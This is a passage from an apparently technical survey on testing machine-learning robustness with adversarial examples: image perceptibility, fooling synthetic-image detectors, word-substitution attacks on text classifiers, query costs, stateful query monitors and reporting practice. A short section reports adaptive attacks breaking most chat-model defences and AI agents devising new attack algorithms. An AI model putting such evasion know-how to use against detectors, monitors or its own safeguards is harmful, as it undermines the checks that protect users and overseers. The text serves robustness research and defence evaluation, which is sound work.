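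Another test is to ask people whether an image looks real. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They counted an attack as imperceptible only if its average rating was demonstrably within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a study with few participants can miss even a visible change. All six attacks they tested, including DiffAttack, failed to meet this criterion. The comparison with real photographs is necessary because even these averaged only 0.92 in one of the experiments. The ratings measure whether people notice a change, but not whether they would still give the picture the same label.

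Another reply is to replace the pixel norm with a perceptual distance, which compares two images by features that should matter to people. The size of a pixel change is a poor guide to how visible it is. In Shaar and colleagues' study, DiffAttack changed pixels more than GI-FGSM did, yet people took its images for originals three times as often. But Fazlija and colleagues cite evidence that the standard perceptual measures also predict human judgement poorly. FID is even less suitable for checking labels, because it compares whole sets of images and can't show whether the church in a particular image has become a tower.

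Limits on the latent code are easy to apply but hard to interpret, because the same distance can mean a slight change in one generator and a different object in another. Even within one study, Song and colleagues used limits (ε) ranging from 0.001 to 0.1. Fazlija and colleagues point out that such limits keep an image close to the kind of data the generator learned, but not necessarily close to the original in appearance.

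Song and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that when the generator and the classifier disagree about a picture, the classifier should be wrong more often, because the generator expands a short code into many pixels and should be less sensitive to small changes in its input. They prove the underlying result only for random linear functions, and practice can depart far from it, as the figures for the digit 1 show.

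A second classifier is a cheaper judge than a person, but it can also make mistakes. *AT-GAN* (2019) argues that an image can satisfy the GAN's classifier without looking realistic to a person. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) adds that such a judge restricts the test to images on which the judge is robust. It proposes broader class labels and requires the attack to supply a nearby non-adversarial image as evidence of what the adversarial image shows. This helps, but someone still has to decide whether the two images show the same thing.

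### Tricker and detectors of synthetic images

The label problem disappears when the classifier's task is to detect AI-generated images, because a synthetic image stays synthetic however much another network alters it. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) tests such detectors with Tricker. Tricker is an encoder-decoder, like the perturbation generators described earlier, but it redraws the whole picture. It doesn't search codes for each image. Its training rewards pictures that a frozen detector accepts as real and penalises differences from the input.

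They tested four detectors on images from five generators. Before the attack, the detectors flagged 90.4% of the synthetic images on average. When Tricker had trained against the same detector and generator, the share flagged fell to 0.71%. Two gradient attacks that optimise each image separately, MIG and MuMoDIG, reduced it to 1.56% and 0.35%.

Tricker usually worked on images from generators it had not trained on, as long as the detector was the same. Transfer between detectors was much less reliable and could depend on which detector Tricker had trained against. On images from unfamiliar generators, the detector GramNet flagged only 6.20% when Tricker had trained against another detector, RINE, but RINE flagged 96.36% when Tricker had trained against GramNet. A tester who tried only one direction could conclude that the attack transfers almost perfectly or not at all.

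The detectors still flagged 68.0% of Tricker's images, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG, averaged over all pairs of different detectors with familiar generators. Tricker is therefore the weakest of the three against an unknown detector. Its main advantage is speed, at 13 milliseconds per image. Including training time, it becomes faster overall than the other attacks after roughly 600 to 8,000 images, depending on the detector.

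JPEG compression lowers the share of flagged images to 55.1% even without an attack. With Tricker's transferred attack, the share after compression is 54.8%, so the attack adds almost nothing. Awad and colleagues write that compression improves Tricker's transfer, because the share of attacked images that are flagged falls from 68.0% to 54.8%. Tests of detectors need to include compression without an attack as a control, since images are often compressed when people upload them.

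### Which test answers which question

A norm-bounded test is the right choice for studying small changes to known inputs, such as sensor noise or an attacker who can alter an image only slightly. It is also better for comparing models, because everyone can apply the same limit and reuse the existing labels. A latent search cannot replace it, because a generator with a 64-number code can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible 784-pixel images and may be unable to reproduce the fine noise that a pixel attack would use.

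A latent search is more useful when an attacker can supply a completely new input. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign made with an unusual size or font to mislead a classifier. A photograph of that sign would not be within a small ℓ∞ distance of any existing photograph. The same search can help a developer find mistakes on plausible inputs missing from the test set, and the altered strokes or roofs may show what caused the mistakes.

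If the search finds no misleading inputs, that result applies only to pictures the generator can draw and codes the search reached. For example, searching a generator trained on daytime street scenes gives little evidence of how the model would classify a sign at night. Before treating a failed search as evidence of robustness, the tester should check that the generator can reproduce a varied sample of real inputs from the setting where the model will be used.

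## Text, time series and other inputs with strict rules

An image attack can change pixels by a single brightness step, which nobody sees, but even the smallest change to a sentence alters a letter or word and is visible to any reader. An attack can use a gradient to decide how to move the numbers that represent a word, but the resulting numbers usually don't match any word. Most text attacks therefore choose from a list of substitutes and check each result against rules.

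Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort these rules into four kinds:

- The text keeps its meaning.
- The text gains no grammatical errors.
- The text stays close to the original, character by character.
- Readers have no reason to suspect that somebody altered it.

The tester picks rules that fit the attacker. Someone sharing a pirated PDF, for example, may not care if readers notice the alteration. The correct answer must also stay the same, and keeping the meaning doesn't always ensure this. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

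### Counting the candidates

Because the substitutes come from a list, the tester can count the perturbation set. Suppose a sentence has 10 replaceable words with 5 substitutes each. Each word has six options, including the original, so there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions of the sentence. At 1,000 queries a second, trying them all would take about 17 hours.

Limiting the number of changed words makes the set much smaller. If at most two of the ten words may change, there are 50 versions with one change and 45 × 25 = 1,125 with two. The total is 1,175, which is few enough to try them all. Allowing a third change raises the total to 16,175. Exhaustive search therefore makes sense for short texts with tight limits. A verifier can sometimes cover larger sets, but when it can't, the tester has to search only part of the set.

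### A genetic attack on words

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm. Their attack changes a sentence in four steps:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common ones such as "a" and "to".
2. Find up to eight words with similar meanings. The attack compares lists of numbers that represent the words, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart.
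3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model.
4. Query the target with each of the four, and keep the one that gives the wrong class the highest probability.

The attack starts with 60 copies of the text, each altered in this way. It then produces children that take each word from one of two parents, and changes one more word in each child. The attack fails if no copy fools the model within 20 generations. A full run takes about 5,000 queries.

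One target was an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word) that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attack could change up to 20% of the words in a review. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, replacements such as "horrific" for "terrible" and "youngsters" for "kids" turned the prediction from negative to positive. Repeatedly making the same kind of change to a single copy of each review succeeded on only 52%.

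The other target was a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The attack could change at most 25% of the words in the second sentence, and it succeeded on 70% of 500 sentence pairs. The second sentences have nine words on average, so the limit usually allows two changes. With four substitutes per word, there are 612 ways to change one or two of nine words. Trying them all would take far fewer queries than a full run of the genetic algorithm.

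### Particle swarms

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses particle swarm optimisation. The search records the best version so far of each candidate sentence and the best version across the whole group. In each round, a candidate may copy words from its own best version and then from the group's best. Early rounds favour the candidate's own best, which keeps the candidates varied, and later rounds favour the group's best. The search may then replace one word at random, and this becomes less likely as more of the candidate's words change.

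A number $v$ for each word controls the copying. The word changes with probability $1/(1+e^{-v})$, and the update is

$$v \leftarrow \omega v+(1-\omega)\,\big[I(p,x)+I(g,x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate's current word, $p$ and $g$ are the words at the same position in the candidate's own best version and in the group's best version, and ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run. The paper sets $I$ to 1 when the two words match and to −1 when they differ. With these signs, if a word keeps differing from both best versions, $v$ approaches −2, where the chance of copying is only 12%. With the signs reversed, that chance would be 88%. The printed signs are probably a mistake, because they make the search avoid the words it should copy.

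Zang and colleagues also drew substitutes from a different source, HowNet, a database that describes words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. The attack treats words with the same description as interchangeable. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word, compared with 3 or 4 from WordNet, a database of synonyms. But many of the extra substitutes are loose matches, such as "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham" for "pie".

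The attacks targeted BERT, a language model from 2018, using single sentences from film reviews. With WordNet synonyms, the swarm succeeded 80.9% of the time, a genetic algorithm 78.4% and a greedy search 64.6%. Switching the swarm from WordNet to HowNet raised its success rate to 91.2%, a larger gain than replacing the genetic algorithm with the swarm.

### Comparing searches with the same allowed edits

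Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared the searches while holding the substitutes and the rules fixed. Besides the genetic algorithm and the swarm, they tested three simpler methods:

- Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best single change, and repeats. For the sentence with 10 words and 5 substitutes each, this takes at most 50 + 45 + … + 5 = 275 queries.
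- Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts after each round.
- Word ranking first deletes each word in turn to see how much the score changes. It then replaces the words in order of importance, which takes at most 10 + 50 = 60 queries.

The table shows results for attacks on BERT that replace words with WordNet synonyms. Each success cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack. The last column covers only the Yelp reviews on which every method succeeded.

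| Search | Yelp reviews (long) | Film reviews (one sentence) | Words changed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9%, 118 | 53.4%, 24 | 11.2% |
| Word ranking | 54.3%, 238 | 54.0%, 40 | 9.4% |
| Greedy | 63.2%, 1,480 | 59.4%, 69 | 4.8% |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 67.3%, 9,674 | 65.8%, 303 | 4.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1%, 8,257 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 6.7% |
| Particle swarm | 74.9%, 28,971 | 65.4%, 2,078 | 9.7% |

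On single sentences, beam search did as well as the swarm with about a seventh of the queries. On long reviews the swarm succeeded more often, but it took three times as many queries and changed twice as many words, which gave it more chances to damage the meaning. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and word ranking for anything longer than a few sentences, unless queries are plentiful.

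The choice of substitutes mattered more than the choice of search. On the Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time with close neighbours from a word embedding, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. An attack that changes both the search and the word list can therefore seem to have a better search when it only has looser rules about which words it can substitute.

TextFooler, a greedy attack, had a higher reported success rate than the genetic attack, but it accepted word pairs with a similarity of 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's rules, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of single-sentence film reviews and the greedy search on 91.1%. The genetic algorithm needed 3,226 queries on average, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

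### Many successful substitutions changed the meaning

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Later studies found much worse results for many attacks.

One cause is that a word can have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a reasonable substitute for "recommend", but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet without checking the sense. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. The software they used to identify the senses makes some errors, but the gap is large.

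Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four methods changed the meaning of the text. They based this on people's ratings of individual word replacements. For TextFooler, the best of the four methods, only 24% of replacements scored above 5 on a seven-point scale for keeping the meaning. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being acceptable, an attack with three replacements has a 0.24³ = 1.4% chance that all are. This assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. If good replacements tend to occur together, more attacks keep the meaning than the estimate suggests.

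Changing a text's meaning doesn't always change its correct label. A review that praises a cheese instead of a pie is still positive. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label the sentiment of texts from nine attacks. Participants gave the expected label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals, so the attacks don't explain all the disagreement on altered texts.

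People gave the expected label to 84% and 88% of the texts from two genetic attacks, 63.5% of those from the particle swarm, and 55.4% of those from two attacks that take their substitutes from a language model. The last figure is little better than guessing, because there are only two possible labels. A language model proposes words that fit the context, and "good" and "bad" often fit equally well, so a substitution can change the correct label.

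Meaning matters more in fact-checking, where changing one name can make a true statement false. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses beam search to delete words or replace them with substitutes from a language model. On fact-checking texts, the attack almost always fooled a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to resist attack, and an automatic measure gave the altered texts an average similarity of 0.84 out of 1 to the originals. But when human judges rated a sample of altered texts, almost all made to fool this model, they found that only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

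### Choosing how strict to be

Looser rules raise the success rate but may add few valid attacks. Zang and colleagues relaxed the genetic attack's rules and had people label 200 of the resulting texts for each model. Multiplying the success rate by the share that kept the right label gives a rough rate of valid successes:

| Target and rules | Success rate | Kept the label | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
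| BERT, original rules | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49% |
| BERT, looser rules | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47% |
| LSTM, original rules | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44% |
| LSTM, looser rules | 90.3% | 59.5% | 54% |

Against BERT, the looser rules raised the success rate by 17 points without producing more valid attacks. Against the LSTM, they did produce some.

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. On five datasets, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. On the Yelp reviews, removing the word-similarity rule raised the rate from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

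The low figures may make BERT look more robust than it is, because strict limits also reject good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements with similarity scores well below Morris's limits. No automatic cut-off cleanly separates valid texts from invalid ones, so a tester should report results at more than one setting and have people label a sample from each.

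People find word substitution hard too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers chose the replacements, and only 58% of the texts that fooled the model kept their intended sentiment. Some sentences may have no valid substitution that fools the model.

A newer option is to have a language model check the results. *LBA* (2026), which describes a label-only word attack for small query budgets, uses GPT-4o alongside human labellers to assess meaning and fluency. Using a model makes it practical to check every text, but the tester still needs human labels on a sample to measure the model's errors.

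### Trained generators for time series

A time series, such as a day's electricity readings, can be changed by small amounts, so gradients and generators work as they do for images. Baronov and colleagues tested their generator method, GENADA, on three two-class datasets: PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (measurements of fruit purée). The table gives fooling rates for iterative FGSM, then for GENADA.

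| Data | LSTM | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 11.3%, 67.4% | 67.4%, 66.1% | 88.7%, 74.4% |
| GunPoint | 82.0%, 77.3% | 96.9%, 90.7% | 98.9%, 87.3% |
| Strawberry | 87.3%, 78.9% | 89.3%, 95.1% | 96.9%, 97.3% |

Iterative FGSM beat GENADA in six of the nine comparisons, even though GENADA's figures are the best from several generator designs, each with a one-step and a multi-step version. GENADA's main advantage, as with other generators, is speed. GunPoint has only 50 training series, which is very few for training a generator.

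The largest difference, on the PowerCons LSTM, is probably due to a problem with the gradient attack, because a single FGSM step fooled that model on 36.1% of series and ten smaller steps should not normally do worse. With two classes, the fooling rate also counts every wrong prediction that the attack corrects.

Baronov and colleagues impose only one validity rule, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. Because the one-step generator moves every reading up or down by the full limit, the perturbation can jump by 0.6 to 0.8 from one reading to the next. Such jumps may be realistic for a household's electricity use, but not for a moving hand. Baronov and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient attacks often leave visible jagged patterns and that GENADA can too.

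A tester can limit how much the perturbation changes between neighbouring readings, or generate the perturbation at a few points and draw a smooth curve through them. The perturbed readings must also be physically possible, so a meter that measures only consumption can't show a negative reading.

### Tables of data and malware

The rows of a table often have to follow exact rules. Suppose a loan application lists an income of 40,000, a debt of 10,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.25. An attack that changes only the ratio to 0.20 produces an application whose figures contradict each other. A real applicant could reach that ratio by cutting the debt to 8,000 or raising the income to 50,000, and the bank might then be right to approve the loan. Similarly, the number of children must be a whole number, an applicant can't change their date of birth, and a job category can't be half "teacher"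 and half "nurse".

The simplest solution is to search only over the fields an applicant could change and calculate the others from them, so that every candidate satisfies the formulas. Random and evolutionary search can work this way directly, while a gradient attack on all the fields would need to correct its result after each step, which might undo the progress. A single norm limit also makes little sense across a table, because one more year of age and one more unit of income are not comparable changes.

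An altered malware file must still run and do what the original did. Many detectors use features calculated from the file, such as its size and the system functions it uses. An attack that changes these features directly may describe a program that nobody could build. A convincing test therefore has to alter real files and check their behavior in an isolated environment.

Those checks can take much longer than a query, so the tester should report the number of both. Checking simple rules first and running only the files that already fool the detector saves time, but the search may then use all its queries on files that don't work. Dong and colleagues describe evolutionary searches that replace some slow evaluations with a faster approximate model. Other searches keep several solutions with different balances of attack strength and stealth, so the tester doesn't have to choose one balance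 in advance.

### Chat models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for chat models using attacks adapted to each defence, including searches guided by language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many of those papers had used a fixed set of known attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents mostly recombined parts of the existing algorithms and tuned their settings.

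## Choosing a method and judging a robustness result

The choice of method depends mostly on the tester's access to the model and how many inputs they need to attack. It also depends on what they want to conclude if the attack finds nothing. The table compares the methods on these points and includes PGD for reference.

| Method | Access needed | Cost before the first input | Cost per input | What it shows if it finds no error |
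|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Full | None | Tens to thousands of gradient computations | Little, if the model masks its gradients |
| Exhaustive search | Labels | None | One query per allowed change (199,920 for one pixel on MNIST) | No change on the list misleads the model |
| Random sampling | Labels | None | As many queries as the tester chooses | After k draws, probably fewer than 3/k of the changes mislead the model |
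| Random search | Scores | None | From about ten to 10,000 queries, more on robust models | This search failed within its budget |
| Boundary Attack and its successors | Labels | An image that the model already gets wrong | Thousands to over a million queries | It always ends with an error, so only the distance counts |
| Differential evolution, one pixel | Scores | None | Up to 40,400 queries | Little, because most changes remain untried |
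| Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies | Scores, or labels in some versions | None | Hundreds to millions of queries | Nothing about patterns that the encoding can't express |
| Generator trained on the target | Full, during training | Often millions of evaluations | One forward pass | Little, because the training may have failed |
| Generator trained on a surrogate | None | Often millions of evaluations | One forward pass | Very little, because the surrogate may differ from the target |
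| Search in a generative model | Labels, or full for gradients | A trained generative model | Up to hundreds of thousands of queries, plus human labelling | Nothing about pictures that the generator can't draw |

Unless a complete search or a verifier's proof is possible, it makes sense to run several attacks. With full access, a tester can run PGD from several starting points, then a random search. With access only to scores, random search is the natural first choice because it needs no preparation. If the tester can't query the target at all, they can use either a generator or an iterative attack on a surrogate, and the best iterative attacks now transfer better than generators.

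### When a generator pays for itself

If training a generator takes $T$ evaluations of a model and a search takes $q$ per image, the generator uses fewer evaluations in total after about $T/q$ images. For illustration, suppose a tester trains the generator by going through the 1.2 million ImageNet training images ten times. Each time, every image needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. The backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so together they count as three evaluations. Training then takes 10 × 1.2 million × 3 = 36 million evaluations.

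Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries per image to mislead an ordinary ResNet-50. At that rate, the generator becomes more efficient than Square Attack only after about 490,000 images. Counting the generator's own computation would raise that number.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the search needs 1,000 queries per image, the generator becomes more efficient overall after 36,000 images, and at 10,000 queries per image it takes only 3,600. But the model is hardest to fool on images that use up a search's whole query budget, and a generator will probably fail on many of them too. Training on fewer images also lowers the threshold. With 10,000 training images, ten passes take 300,000 evaluations, and the generator becomes more efficient overall after about 4,100 images if it still works well.

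In many tests, then, a generator's main advantage is that it is fast and needs no queries once trained, rather than that it takes less computation in total. Xiao and colleagues' trained AdvGAN could perturb 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately. On a graphics card that evaluates 1,000 images a second, the training in the example would take ten hours, while Square Attack could handle 1,000 images in little more than a minute, so Square Attack is the better choice for someone who owns the model and has 1,000 test images.

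### Prices and rate limits

Each query to a public interface may cost money. Google Cloud detects labels in 1,000 images free each month, then charges $1.50 per 1,000 images, and $1.00 per 1,000 above five million. Its Product Search image service allows 1,800 requests a minute per project, however many applications or IP addresses share the project. The table applies these prices and this limit to some attacks from earlier sections, assuming one image per request.

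| Attack | Queries | Price | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, 1,000 images at 73 queries each | 73,000 | $108 | 41 minutes |
| Square Attack, 1,000 images at 10,000 queries each | 10 million | $12,500 | 3.9 days |
| One-pixel differential evolution, one image | 40,400 | $59 | 22 minutes |
| Boundary Attack until it converges, one image | 1.2 million | $1,800 | 11 hours |

Waiting for the model's answers can slow a random search further, because each step depends on the previous answer. If each answer takes a fifth of a second, 10,000 steps on one image take 33 minutes, though the tester can attack other images in the meantime. Exhaustive search and random sampling avoid this delay because their queries can run in parallel.

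*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) points out that a query is worse for an attacker if a security system flags it as harmful.

An interface that returns less information makes the search harder. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks in *SoK*. They report that the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to every score succeeded on nearly all. They also adapted Square Attack to an interface that returns only the top class and its score. The adapted version beat the previous best attack for that setting but mostly did worse than a label-only attack, which ignores the score. A tester with partial scores should therefore run a label-only attack as well.

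### Query monitoring

A service can also look for attacks in its record of past queries. Most searches send many slightly different versions of the same image, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed comparing each query with earlier ones from the same account and cancelling the account if several are too similar. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them in random order. They measured each attack by the number of accounts it used up.

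*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares short fingerprints of queries from all accounts instead of whole images. It flagged most of the tested attacks after two to six queries, although those attacks needed thousands to succeed. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a different image, lasted longer, but *Blacklight* still caught it after fewer than 40 queries on average. When the service rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded.

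Other researchers have since found ways around these early monitors. Making a monitor more sensitive causes more false alarms, because some ordinary users also send similar images, such as long runs of almost identical frames from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a check on how the model's scores change over time. An attack chooses each query using the answers to earlier ones, which leaves a pattern in the scores that they don't expect from camera frames. Their monitor detected up to 100% of attacks, including Square Attack and SimBA, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%. They give the corresponding figures for earlier monitors as 97% and 42%.

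A false alarm rate of 6% is still high for a busy service. If 100 out of 100,000 series of queries are attacks, a monitor that catches them all would also raise about 6,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

Monitoring queries does nothing against a generator trained on a surrogate, because the attacker makes the perturbation without sending any. It also doesn't help if attackers have the model on their own hardware. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model with encrypted weights on a user's device, which the user can query without limit. An owner should therefore test the model with the monitor off, then with it on. If a monitor blocks a search after five queries, the tester learns that the monitor works but almost nothing about the model's robustness.

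### One robust model under different attacks

Researchers rarely test generators and searches on the same model. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is the *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack an MNIST network they had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and published the accuracy that remained on the 10,000 test images.

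| Attack | Access | Work per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run of 100 steps | Full | 100 gradients | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 runs of 100 steps | Full | 5,000 gradients | 89.62% |
| AdvGAN | Full, during training | One forward pass | 88.93% |
| Square Attack, up to 50 runs | Scores | Up to 1,000,000 queries | 88.25% |
| PGD with more varied starting points | Full | Not stated | 88.13% |

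The last row shows the best attack with full access when Andriushchenko and colleagues published their result. Square Attack came within 0.12 percentage points of it, or 12 images, without using gradients. But each run could use 20,000 queries, so an image that resisted all 50 runs took a million queries. Counting a gradient as three evaluations, as before, a million queries take about 67 times as much computation as the 50 runs of PGD.

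Budget size seems to matter more here than the type of attack. Running PGD 50 times instead of once lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, more than four times the gap between AdvGAN and Square Attack. SignHunter, which also uses scores, like Square Attack, left accuracy at 91.47%.

AdvGAN's place in the table is uncertain because it may have attacked a different set of weights. Mądry and colleagues released one trained network at the start and kept a second one secret until October 2017. The other rows are for the second network, while Xiao and colleagues describe their target as the "public model". Xiao and colleagues also report 95.23% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 96.36% in the challenge for the same loss. This difference is larger than the gap between AdvGAN and Square Attack, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is stronger. Before the second network's release, AdvGAN's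 perturbations reduced its accuracy to 92.76%, the lowest anyone achieved without access to the weights.

By the time the challenge closed in 2022, the lowest accuracy was 88.00%, only 13 images below the best result in the table. After so many different attacks, the true figure is probably close to 88%, though only a proof could show that it goes no lower. (One entry, at 88.06%, has the impossible date of 29 February 2019. It was probably 2020, which would put it after the 88.13% result.)

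### Common faults in reported results

A comparison can give the attacks unequal budgets, or equal budgets that suit one of them. *BlackboxBench* (2023), which tests many attacks in the same framework, finds that several searches guided by surrogates succeed with very small perturbations, while some transfer attacks need larger ones. Some momentum-based transfer attacks get worse with more steps. A ranking at one perturbation limit and one number of steps may therefore not hold at others.

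Giving every attack the same number of steps can also be misleading, because a step takes longer in some attacks than in others. Suya and colleagues argue that real attackers care about the success rate they can reach in the time available. They compared transfer attacks by giving each one 30 minutes per batch, so faster attacks could take more steps. For searches, they recommend reporting the running time and the number of queries.

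Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can reverse a ranking, as it did for SimBA and Square Attack in the ℓ2 tests on Inception v3. If each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the averages become:

- SimBA: 0.645 × 651 + 0.355 × 10,000 = 3,970
- Square Attack: 0.929 × 1,100 + 0.071 × 10,000 = 1,732

If a success rate includes images that the model already got wrong, a reader should compare it with the model's error rate on unmodified images.

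Weak baselines are harder to spot. The ODS-RGF attack uses surrogate models to guide its queries, and its inventors reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried perturbations made on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images where those failed. This cut Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF. Square Attack also succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

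Sometimes a baseline is weak because of a mistake in its code. The published code for Bandits left out a preprocessing step when selecting the images that the model classified correctly. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this, Bandits failed on 2.0% of images for VGG-16 under the ℓ∞ limit, compared with the 8.4% originally reported. It's worth checking that a baseline reproduces its published results and investigating any difference. Even a baseline that runs correctly may be easy to beat. Wang and colleagues found that four newer gradient attacks transferred no better on average than MI-FGSM.

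Results from a single random seed can also be misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated Square Attack with ten seeds. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the attack averaged 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2. On a robust MNIST model under an ℓ2 limit, accuracy averaged 16.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so two runs of the same attack would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. For a trained generator, the training needs to be repeated too, because repeating only the attack doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

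The most serious fault in testing a defence is using attacks that ignore it. Except in the MNIST challenge, Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on defended models using perturbations made for the undefended versions. They acknowledge that this attacker is weaker because it doesn't know about the defence. Such a test can show that some perturbations still fool the defended model, but a low success rate is poor evidence that the defence works. To test the defence properly, an attacker has to take it into account, for example by training the generator against the defended model or averaging over any randomness in the defence.

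### How precise a success rate is

A success rate measured on a sample of images has a sampling error. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images succeeds, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Su and colleagues misled VGG16 on 31.4% of 500 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel. The 95% margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(0.314 × 0.686 / 500) = 0.041, or about ±4 percentage points, so the rate over all such images is probably between 27% and 35%. Reducing the margin to one point would require about 8,300 images.

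The rate for Network in Network was 35.2%, which is 3.8 points above VGG16's. The margin of error for that difference is about ±6 points, so we can't tell which of the two networks is more vulnerable. The all-convolutional network's rate was 22.6%, which is 8.8 points below VGG16's, a larger difference than sampling error is likely to explain.

The formula doesn't work when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. In that case the 3/k rule for random draws applies to images too, so zero successes on 500 images mean the success rate is probably below 0.6%.

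Repeating an attack with new seeds doesn't remove this error. In one of the ten-seed tests, a robust MNIST model's accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit averaged 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But each run used 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about ±2 points. On all 10,000 images, with far more queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 88.25%. The extra queries should have lowered the accuracy, so the 1,000 images were probably harder for the model than average.

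When two attacks run on the same images, the tester can compare them more precisely by counting the images on which only one succeeds. Suppose attack A succeeds on 157 of 500 images and attack B on 172, a difference of 3 points. If both succeed on 150 images, A alone succeeds on 7 and B alone on 22. The margin for the difference is 1.96 × √(7 + 22 − 15²/500) / 500, or about ±2 points, so B is probably better. If both succeed on only 110 images, A alone succeeds on 47 and B alone on 62. The margin is then about ±4 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

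These margins don't account for the possibility that the attack is weak. The range of 27% to 35% describes how often the differential evolution search succeeds on VGG16. The share of images with some misleading one-pixel change may be higher, because the search can miss such a change.

### A reporting checklist

- **Model:** Identify the exact weights and preprocessing, and give the accuracy on unmodified inputs.
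- **Allowed changes:** State the limit and its units, or the rules that replace it. Check every perturbed input after clipping and rounding.
- **Access:** Say whether the attacker saw scores or labels, used surrogates or training data, and knew about the defence.
- **Inputs:** Give the number of inputs, how you chose them, and whether the success rate includes any that the model already got wrong.
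- **Budget:** Report success at several query limits. Count failures at the full budget in at least one average.
- **Preparation:** Include the cost of training and tuning, any queries used to copy the target, and the running time on named hardware.
- **Repeats:** Give the number of seeds and the spread. Say whether one success in any run was enough, and allow competing attacks the same number of runs.
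- **Precision:** Give the margin of error, and compare attacks on the same inputs.
- **Baselines:** Give them the same access and budget, and check that they reproduce their published results.
- **Defences:** Include an attack designed for the defence and at least one that uses no gradients.
- **Labels:** If the changes could alter the correct answer, have people label a random sample.
- **Files:** Publish the perturbed inputs. Entrants in the MNIST challenge had to submit all 10,000 images, so the organisers could check the limit and measure the accuracy themselves.
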